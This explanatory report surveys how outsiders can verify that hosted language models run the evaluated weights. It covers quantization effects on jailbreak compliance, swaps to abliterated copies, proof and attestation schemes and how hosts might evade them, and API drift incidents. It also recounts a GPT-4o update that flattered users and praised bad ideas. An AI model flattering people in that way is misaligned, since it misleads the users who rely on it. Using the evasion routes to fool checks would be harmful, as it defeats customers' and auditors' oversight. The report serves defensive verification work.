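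*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* provides the best evidence on why the results vary. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized copies. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious at 4 bits, but only when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it. It then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

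Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among neighbouring weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the refusal rates, with an average change near zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the rates roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore determines the direction of the change, so two 4-bit copies of one model can differ in how often they refuse. With the real errors scaled down to half, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its ability to predict text had hardly changed.

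This may help explain why the two studies disagree. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. The two copies were made with different software and had different rounding errors. The studies also used different prompts, so the copies may differ less than the figures suggest.

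A refusal test can have trouble distinguishing quantization from a partial swap. An endpoint that answers 12% of harmful prompts instead of 2% may be sending a tenth of its traffic to an abliterated copy, or it may be running a single copy slightly damaged by quantization. Repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times should separate the two. A partially swapped endpoint will answer nearly every prompt about a tenth of the time, while a damaged copy should answer mainly a few borderline prompts.

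### Changes in the serving software

Serving software can affect refusals even when the weights are identical, as Xu and colleagues found with one compressed cache format in vLLM. Batching has a much smaller effect. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts in different batch sizes on three small models. An automatic scorer found changes on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones, which suggested that batching affected safety in particular. A manual review found that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In many of the others, the model had still refused but in different words.

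The extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety decisions to change more often than others. The most sensitive model changed 2.39% of its decisions, and the least sensitive changed none. In total, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases from the first experiment. With standard vLLM, 22 changed again, but none did with routines that always add numbers in the same order. So batching can flip a borderline refusal, but it can't explain an endpoint that suddenly answers five clearly harmful requests in a row.

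Changing the hardware and software together may have larger effects. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner mentions differences of sometimes 10 points or more in security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b between an RTX 5090 running Hugging Face's Transformers software and an H100 running vLLM. The GPU and the software both changed, so the comparison can't identify the cause, and Durner's short account doesn't say how many prompts were used.

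### Safeguards outside the weights

Some of the safeguards a developer evaluates are not in the weights. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which training puts into the weights, from system-level ones, such as separate classifiers that screen requests and replies. A system prompt with instructions on what to refuse is also outside the weights. A developer can have all of these in place when it measures the safety of its own service, but someone who downloads the model gets only the model-level safeguards. A host may or may not add its own filters.

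CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, to match what people would get if they hosted the model themselves. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their public filters switched on. The comparison is fair for those two situations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models' safety training from that of the filters. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's API or another host's might give different results, especially for safeguards.

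CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version itself. To check for configuration errors and damage from quantization, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest. Given the Prime Intellect incident, matching those scores looks like weak evidence about refusals. But Z.ai had published no safeguard results for CAISI to reproduce, and Kaya's 8-bit results suggest that the risk from 8-bit quantization was small.

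Filters also complicate a refusal test of somebody else's endpoint. If a host screens out harmful requests before they reach the model, an intruder could swap in an abliterated copy and the refusal rate would barely change. Prime Intellect tested the altered weights, so its figures do not measure what a filter would have caught. When a filter may be hiding a swap, the checker can look at the wording of the refusals, because a filter often returns the same fixed message, while a model usually writes a refusal that fits the request. A customer who moves from a developer's filtered API to a host running the same weights may have the opposite problem, seeing refusals fall sharply and wrongly suspecting a swap. Comparing the endpoint with an unfiltered reference copy would settle the question.

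## Can a host prove which weights produced an answer?

A cooperating host can give a checker evidence about the calculation behind a reply, and this evidence is harder to fake than the text alone. The host can attach a cryptographic proof, run the model on a machine whose processor signs a statement about what it has loaded, or supply enough detail for someone to repeat the calculation. Customers usually can't force a host to do any of this. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt on their own against a provider.

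### Repeating the calculation

Because the host has already supplied every token of the reply, a checker who has the weights can feed the prompt and reply to the model together and get its probabilities for all positions in one pass, without generating the reply again. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model often processes text three to five times faster this way than when it generates.

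Reading the host's own text also limits the effect of rounding. If rounding changes one token, the checker still continues from the host's tokens, so the rest of the comparison isn't affected.

Karvonen and colleagues' method Token-DiFR adds a shared random seed. Programs such as vLLM pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A checker who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the host should have picked, and measure how far the host's token fell short:

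$$\delta=\bigl(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t}\bigr)-\bigl(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. The checker's choice is *t̂* and the host's is *t\**. The next table shows an invented case at temperature 1.

| Candidate token | Logit | Random number | Total | δ if the host picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
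| New | 4.60 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 3.80 |

Rounding could lead an honest host to pick "New", but not "Boston". In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so most scores are 0 and the checker has to average over many tokens. To set the limit for that average, the checker first collects replies from honest copies on different GPUs and sees how high their averages go.

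Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They measured detection with the AUC, which is 1 if the scores perfectly separate altered copies from honest ones and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. They considered only limits that flag at most 1% of honest samples. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

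Small changes were harder to detect when the host and the checker used different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, the average score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the difference.

The limit also determines which changes count as harmless. On the same model, Hugging Face's software produced honest differences about as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache, and the researchers left that software out of their main results. For checkers who can't collect samples from many machines, they suggest using an 8-bit cache to define the acceptable noise. That would be risky for safety behaviour, because such a limit might accept the 8-bit cache format that weakened refusals in Xu and colleagues' tests.

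A seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, the checker can still measure how probable the host's tokens are on average under the reference, but a host can make a 4-bit copy score normally by adjusting the temperature. Token-DiFR still detected the copy after the same adjustment. At temperature 0, the formula no longer uses random numbers, so anyone with an open model's weights can use Token-DiFR without the host's help.

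### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

When the host and the checker pick the same token, that token gives Token-DiFR no evidence. But a 4-bit copy of the model can reach the same token through slightly different activations. If the host records some of these activations, the checker has much more to compare.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes one way to keep the record small. The host takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, finds a polynomial that passes through their positions and values, and sends only the polynomial's coefficients. The checker runs the model over the same text, evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest activations, and compares the values, allowing for small differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

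*TOPLOC* reports detecting every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for smaller changes, saying that it fails to detect quantization when it uses a single limit for all models. The limit seems to be the problem, because the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens when they fitted a separate limit for each model.

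In Activation-DiFR, the host multiplies its activations by a random matrix generated from a seed it shares with the checker. This compresses several thousand numbers per token to a handful, such as eight, while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. The checker does the same and measures how far apart the two short lists are. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 to 20 were typically enough to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the same accuracy, the host had to send 25% to 75% less data than with earlier methods.

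Fingerprints of this kind show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could write a reply with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over the finished reply once, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues answer that the host would still have to pay to run the advertised model. But if reading is three to five times faster than writing, as they say, the host could save a lot of money. Token-DiFR detects this substitution because the cheaper model's tokens would often differ from those the seed requires.

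Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when training its model *INTELLECT-2* (2025) using replies generated by computers it did not control. Its own machines checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the replies were generated, and the company paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. It could also check just a random sample, since nobody knew in advance which batches the sample would include. If a host cheats on one batch in ten, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of catching it at least once, and 44 checks have a 99% chance.

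All these methods require the checker to have the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Token-DiFR also requires the seed. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts could use these methods. A developer could still use them to check the companies that host its model under licence.

### Checking a calculation without the weights

A checker can sometimes verify a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Suppose a table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 7). The correct output is (19, 43), because 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43.

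Before the test, someone with the weights picks two secret random numbers, say 1 and 10. They multiply the first row by 1 and the second by 10, add the results and get (31, 42). The checker can then test any output with two short sums:

$$1\times 19+10\times 43=449 \qquad 31\times 5+42\times 7=449$$

If the host returns (19, 44), the first sum becomes 459 and the check fails. The checker needed only (31, 42) and the two secret numbers. This saves nothing in the example, but in a table with thousands of rows, one row of combined numbers replaces them all. If the secret numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong output has almost no chance of passing.

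*Maverick* (2026), a checking method and not Meta's model, applies this idea to live conversations. Llama 4's weights take up about 400 GB, but the customer's computer stores only 3.3 GB, and the host does no work beyond running the model. The customer's computer must take part while the model runs, and only someone with the secret numbers can do the check. The method therefore suits a customer who wants reassurance more than one who wants to show evidence to others.

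### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can convince anyone, even months later. The host first commits to the weights by hashing them in small blocks, then hashing those hashes in groups, and so on until one short value remains. Changing any weight would change that value. The host can later reveal a single block and show that it was part of the committed weights.

For each reply, the host records the intermediate results of the calculation and commits to them too. It then has to use random combinations, much like the 1 and 10 above, to show that the results follow from the weights and the prompt. These random numbers don't need to be secret, because the host computes them by hashing its own commitments. It can't know them before it has fixed the results, and changing a result changes the numbers.

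These proofs used to be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to prepare and then 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems announced in November 2026 are much faster.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that runs on one GPU. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Across three Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion weights, each proof is 106 to 477 MiB, and a checker can verify it in 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or the weights.

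A Sable proof covers the whole reply. It shows that the host chose each token by the agreed rule and stopped where the model stopped, so the host can't pass off a shortened reply as complete. The random choices depend on a number the customer supplies. The customer also has to convert the prompt to tokens independently, because the host could otherwise add a hidden system prompt and prove a reply to a different input.

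The commitment must also come from a trustworthy source. If the host supplied it, the proof would show only that the host used weights of its own choosing. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the developer's files and Solberg's conversion program, much as they would a file hash.

Because of rounding, ordinary arithmetic gives no single correct result to prove, so Solberg had to change the model. Sable uses a version that works entirely in whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding step, and the host has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit model on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models fared better, scoring within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

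A Sable proof is therefore exact evidence about a model slightly different from the one the developer evaluated. As with a quantized copy, the developer's scores and refusal rates don't automatically apply to the model covered by the proof.

Sable is also unsuitable for closed weights, because each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. A busy host that proved every reply could produce that many quickly.

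### Hiding the weights

The other system, FlashProve, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic built it with outside researchers and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, much smaller than Sable's, and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

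Proving takes a lot of GPU time, however. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. It needed about 72 times as much GPU time on average as vLLM on eight of the same GPUs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A host could hardly prove every reply at that rate, but it could commit to all of them and then prove a random sample.

FlashProve's proofs also cover less. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a proof by default checks only the token that follows the text, though an option checks every token of a reply against a looser rule. Neither checks random sampling, and a host can cut a reply short and still pass. The tests used a whole-number version of a third party's 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick. Its top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

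The team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, which gives the mathematics unusually strong support. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Both systems require the host to replace its normal serving software with software that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's design, tries to avoid this. The host serves the model as usual, with any number format, batching and random sampling, and records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program proves a random selection of the steps. Each step must agree with the committed weights to within the rounding error the host declared in advance. Because every check starts from the host's own recorded inputs, rounding errors don't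 build up from one layer to the next.

Because of this tolerance, a host can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time at the default settings. Song argues that realistic ways to save computation are cruder, such as sending a request to a smaller model, which makes every step wrong. That argument is reasonable for a host that wants to save money, but much weaker for an attacker who wants to change a few words. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

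The arithmetic shows why a stricter limit would be costly. If at least half of the steps are wrong, each random check has at most a one in two chance of missing them, so 105 checks all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The number has to be this small because a dishonest host can prepare a false proof, see which steps the random numbers select, and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves

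$$2^{64}\times 2^{-105}=2^{-41}$$

or less than one in a trillion. The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups, 315 in all. To catch a host that gets only a tenth of the steps wrong, it would need 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving cost.

*FlashProve-Next* refers to production services in its title, but the largest complete demonstrations used small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU. The same prover also ran on a 4-billion-weight model at a reduced development setting. Song proved one part of Qwen3-30B-A3B's calculation during live serving, with the relevant weights public. The faster prover still lacks a complete argument that its proofs reveal nothing about the weights. Song's design would suit closed models well if it worked at full size, but the published results are far from showing that it does.

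### Protected hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run software in a protected mode, usually called a trusted execution environment (TEE), where even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and produces an attestation, which is the hash signed with a key that the chip's maker vouches for.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a customer uses an attestation. The customer's software requests the attestation, checks the chip maker's signature and compares the attested hash with one computed from published source code. If the hashes match, the software encrypts the prompt so that only that machine can read it. Some hosts also keep public logs of their attestations, so an auditor can later find out which code ran on a given day.

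The hash of the code does not by itself identify the weights, so a host could run exactly the published program with a different model. To prevent this, the measured code has to contain the expected hash of the weight files and load only files that match it. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey of such systems, cites Modelwrap, a product from the company Tinfoil that links a commitment to the weights with the attested software.

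Attestation requires no separate proof for each reply, and it can hide the weights from customers. It also lets customers see some of the host's choices. For example, the name of NEAR AI's public configuration file for the model GLM-5.3-Flash indicates 4-bit weights, so customers can at least tell that the host has quantized the model.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip maker. Song objects that it depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from timing or power use. It also works only on particular hardware, and Song says it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

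### Phala and NEAR AI

Two incidents in November 2026 show other ways attestation can fail. Both involved hosts that sell protected inference as their main advantage over ordinary hosts.

Phala was apparently one of the three hosts that the experiment with planted credentials exposed that month. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for software development, so its protection was off. The intruder also had to get through other Phala systems that the hardware never covered. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the attack had Phala used it properly. Somebody had already reported similar problems with bypass modes on Phala's live service.

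Before sending anything, a customer can check the attestation of the machine that will answer, to avoid relying on a protection that has been switched off. But most of Phala's customers came through OpenRouter, and a customer who uses an intermediary may leave this check to the intermediary or skip it. OpenRouter stopped sending traffic to Phala after 11 November.

The hardware at NEAR AI worked as intended, but the software inside had a flaw. NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, which has a function for updating the weights while the program is running. NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect this function. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker got access to the controls and ran malicious code inside the protected machine. Miller doesn't report that the attacker changed a model.

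An attestation of the software at startup would have been accurate but misleading. It would have shown that the machine started the published program, but that program could replace its own weights. A hash of the weights taken at loading would be out of date after the first replacement. To prevent unrecorded replacements, a host has to remove the replacement function from the attested code, or make the code hash any new weights and record the hash in a signed log before using them.

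Outsiders can look for such flaws in published code, but they may not find enough of them. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases. It noted the missing password in August but missed the two weaknesses that made the attack possible. Miller says the software has had only one professional audit, in 2025, which covered only a shared component. Several volunteers, including Miller, also overlooked a different flaw in another protected service.

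### Recomputing a sample in protected hardware

A protected machine can also act as the checker. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for closed models that may be too large to fit in protected memory. The host runs the model on ordinary GPUs and saves the activations at a few boundaries between groups of layers. It immediately sends hashes of these activations to the customer, so it can't alter the activations later without detection.

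The customer then picks some groups of layers at random. A protected machine at the host loads only the weights for those layers, confirms their hashes, repeats that part of the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The customer learns whether the results match but doesn't see the weights. Adjacent groups share a boundary, so if every group passes, the whole calculation does too. Jin and colleagues report a modest overhead. They assume that the hardware is secure and that the customer already has a trustworthy hash of the original model.

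AFTUNE can check fine-tuning in the same way, by repeating randomly chosen training steps. If a developer keeps tuning a model after its safety tests, an auditor could confirm that the final weights came from the tested checkpoint through the training the developer described. The model might still perform differently on the safety tests after that training.

The next table compares the methods from the point of view of someone deciding which evidence to ask for.

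| Method | Can the weights stay secret from the checker? | Reported cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | No | One pass over the reply, and nothing extra for the host | The reference copy and the limit for rounding noise |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | No | One pass, plus usually less than about 8 bytes per token | The same, and that the model also wrote the text |
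| Sable | No, because repeated proofs reveal them | 41 to 50 times the computation | The cryptography, the prover's design and the published commitment |
| FlashProve | Yes | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | The same |
| FlashProve-Next | Yes, by design | 450 seconds of GPU time for a very small model | The same, and that nobody exploits the tolerance |
| Attestation | Yes | Protected hardware, but no proof for each reply | The chip maker and all the software inside |
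| AFTUNE | Yes | Modest, according to Jin and colleagues | The chip maker and the original hash |

For an open-weight model, Token-DiFR seems the best choice for a checker with suitable GPUs, since it takes little compute and also checks the sampling. Sable makes more sense when the checker has no GPUs or needs evidence that will convince someone else. For a closed model in everyday use, attestation is the only method here that hosts already run at full size.

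### Linking a score to the weights

A proof that a reply came from committed weights doesn't show that the developer evaluated those weights unless the published scores carry the same commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for developing verifiable inference partly because it would let an auditor or user tell whether a running model is the one third parties evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

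With an open-weight model, the developer could do this without new cryptography by publishing every test prompt, seed, setting and reply along with the checkpoint's hash. Anyone with the weights could use Token-DiFR to confirm that the replies came from that checkpoint, then grade them again. Checking a random sample would be enough to make large-scale fraud risky. If 10 of 100 replies were false, checking 20 would find at least one about 90% of the time.

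Cryptographic proofs would let people without the weights do the same. JailbreakBench, a small safety test, has 100 harmful requests. Based on Solberg's figures, proving all 100 replies for Qwen2.5-32B would take about two and a half hours on one GPU and cost $6.40 if each request and reply together took up 4,096 tokens. The proofs would fill about 13 GiB, and checking them would take just over half an hour on one processor core. Most refusals are much shorter, so the real cost should be lower.

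Long reasoning tests would take longer to prove. The AIME part of Kimi Vendor Verifier has 960 replies of up to 98,304 tokens. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens, so even if every reply were that short, proving them all would take more than four days on one GPU. The proving time per token also rises with length, because the computation for each token involves all the earlier ones.

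The proofs would cover the model's replies but not how they were scored. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, since anyone can compare the answers with the key. Refusals are harder to check because another language model often classifies replies as refusals or not. The developer would also have to publish that second model's weights and instructions, or prove its outputs in the same way.

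A developer could also run the test several times and publish only the best set of proofs, just as it could enter several variants on Chatbot Arena. At temperature 0, Sable always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so repeating the test gains nothing. At higher temperatures, the evaluator should supply the random number for each question and count any missing proof as a wrong answer. Otherwise, as Solberg warns about hosts in general, the developer could refuse to answer until it got a number it liked.

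When the weights and the questions both have to stay secret, protected hardware is more practical. The machine would load and hash the weights, run the test, mark the answers and sign the score together with the hash, without showing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. A customer's software could later compare that hash with the one attested by the machine answering its requests. The failures at Phala and NEAR AI could happen on either machine, so the evaluator would need to inspect the test machine's software as carefully as the customer inspects the host's.

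The two hashes or commitments also have to refer to the same version of the model. If the developer evaluates 16-bit weights and the host proves that its replies came from a whole-number version, the commitments will rightly differ. The developer would have to rerun its benchmarks and safety tests on the version that the host serves. The signed statement would also need to list filters and other safeguards outside the weights separately. Otherwise, customers could receive the tested weights without the protections that helped them pass the safety test.

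## Why can outsiders not confirm the weights behind a closed API?

To confirm that a served model is the evaluated one, a checker needs something known to come from the evaluated weights, such as a hash, a copy of the files or a set of replies. Anyone with an open-weight model's files can get all three. The developer of a closed model keeps the files private, so nobody else can compute the hash or run a reference deployment to collect replies. The developer also writes the version label that the API returns with each reply.

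Outsiders can therefore sample the service and nothing else. A definition from Zhou and colleagues shows what they are missing. A service has integrity, in their sense, if for every prompt *x* in the customer's workload

$$D\bigl(S(x),\,M^*(x)\bigr)\le\epsilon$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the distribution of replies the customer gets, *M\**(*x*) is the distribution from the model the customer contracted for, and *D* is the distance between the two. The definition also requires the bill to match the tokens used. Customers of an open-weight host can estimate both distributions, but customers of a closed model can't estimate the distance because they can draw replies from *S* but have no independent source of replies from *M\**.

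The remaining option is to compare the service with its own past. A checker can estimate the distance between *S*₀, the service on the first day, and *S*ₜ, the service some weeks later. A large distance means that something changed. If the distance is near zero, the service stayed much the same, but it may have run the wrong model from the start.

An outsider can rerun a benchmark and compare the result with the developer's published score, but this gives only a weak link to *M\**. If the developer reports 80% on 500 questions, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Two runs of the same model can easily differ by up to 5 points, so a different checkpoint with a true score of 77% or 83% would probably go unnoticed. A much lower score is evidence against the developer's description, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, the released o3 scored below its preview,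 and it had both different weights and less computing power per puzzle. Outsiders can sometimes show that a service does not match its published description, but they can't show that it runs the evaluated weights.

### Do snapshots, probabilities or inside access help?

Developers often sell a closed model under both a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a shorter name that moves to newer versions. The dated version, called a snapshot, protects customers from upgrades they didn't ask for. Unlike a pinned commit on Hugging Face, a snapshot's name can stay the same when the developer changes the weights behind it. Outsiders also can't connect a snapshot to an evaluation unless the developer states which snapshot it tested.

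In November 2023 OpenAI added a "system fingerprint" to its API's replies, a code meant to change whenever the company altered the setup behind the model. A new code is a useful warning, but OpenAI generates the code itself, so an unchanged code is no evidence to someone who doubts the company.

Some APIs report each token's log probability, which is more informative than sampled text alone. A checker needs 2,500 replies to estimate a probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, but only one reply if the API reports the log probability. Small changes therefore take far fewer queries to detect, although batching still changes the last digits of the reported values.

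Probabilities can even expose part of the weights. A model's last step multiplies a list of a few thousand numbers by a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 or more. The results for different prompts therefore follow a pattern that depends on the table. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this pattern to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs. An outsider who recovered a layer today could compare today's hosted model with next month's more precisely, but would still need the same layer of the evaluated model to know whether the two matched.

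An auditor with access to the developer's machines could check the weights by hashing them during the safety tests and again on the production servers. The hashes may differ even if the developer is honest, because production copies are often converted for particular hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The auditor would have to repeat each conversion, then find out which servers handle customers' requests. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor, and the result would cover only the day of the visit.

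Protected hardware could in principle replace the auditor with a signed statement that every customer can get at any time. That depends on what the statement covers. The systems that developers of closed models have described so far were designed mainly to keep data private.

### Changes that people noticed from outside

In 2023 many users thought GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions OpenAI dated March and June of that year. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

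Both drops exaggerate the loss of ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study tested only primes, so a model that had merely begun to answer "composite" more often seemed to have lost the ability to identify them. Even in the revised version, 51% is about what a model would score on an equal mix of primes and composites by always giving the same answer. The programs failed largely because the June model enclosed them in formatting marks. The behaviour had clearly changed, but OpenAI had given the new version a new date, so customers who had chosen the March snapshot could keep using it for a while.

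OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It had expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. Users soon posted screenshots of the model flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In a post on 2 May, it explained that it had retrained the model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training signals that had kept flattery in check. Its own tests and its trials on a sample of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

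In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse, and the cause was three faults in Anthropic's serving software. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the software chose lower-quality output more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak.

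Anthropic needed several attempts to establish which models it had been serving badly. It first reported faults in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. By 9 September it had added almost a month of degraded replies from Sonnet 4 and a shorter problem with Haiku 3.5 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Three days later Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list. Anthropic had the weights, the logs and the source code and still took more than five weeks to work this out, so outsiders, who had only the replies, had little chance of finding the cause. Many of them suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money when demand was high. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes its reply that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The detailed account of the bugs makes this denial believable, but Anthropic is the only source for both.

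A similar dispute followed in spring 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to the product, starting with a change to its reasoning effort. Each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says the problems also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, and dates the last fix to 20 April. It also says it could immediately confirm that neither the API nor the software that runs the model was involved. When critics complained that Anthropic had not been open about the problems, the company told Fortune (2026) that its published report had documented the causes in full.

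Outsiders could have tested part of that explanation if they had been sending a fixed set of prompts to the API since February. Unchanged results would have supported Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected and suggested that the fault was in the product. But they would not have revealed the fault itself, because the API was working normally.

### Watching an API for drift

A checker can easily start such a record by collecting many replies to a set of prompts from a dated snapshot, with fixed settings and no extra software in between, and saving the replies, the settings and any version codes. The checker then sends some of the same prompts every day and uses a two-sample test to compare the new replies with the saved ones.

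Testing an API every day requires a much lower false positive rate per test than testing it once. At a 5% rate, an API that never changed would trigger about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a year to about 5%, the daily rate has to be about 0.014%, and a permutation test needs more than 7,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. At that rate, the checker needs more replies each day, or small changes will take longer to detect.

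A checker who compares each day's replies with the previous day's will miss a slow change, because no single step is large enough to stand out. Using the first day's replies as the baseline will eventually catch it. But once the developer has made one acceptable change, every later day's replies will differ from that baseline, so the checker has to start a new one and keep the old one.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, 20 independent probes have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But probes of Anthropic's API would not have been independent, because its "sticky" routing tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server. Several accounts probing at different hours would be more likely to find such a fault than one account sending the same number of prompts.

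When a test flags a change, comparing the same snapshot across several services can help explain it. A snapshot that changes on one service but not another probably has a serving fault. For example, Anthropic reported that at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, went to the wrong servers, compared with 16% on its own service. If the snapshot changes on every service on the same day, new weights or a new system prompt are more likely, though a shared software update could also be the cause. Outsiders cannot confirm the cause without the developer's account.

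### One name for several models

One name can also refer to several models at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. Users who had reached their usage limit got smaller versions. The router failed for part of the day after the launch, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked.

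Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that routed some requests to a weaker model. It did this to let the public use a strong model without giving everyone access to its most dangerous capabilities.

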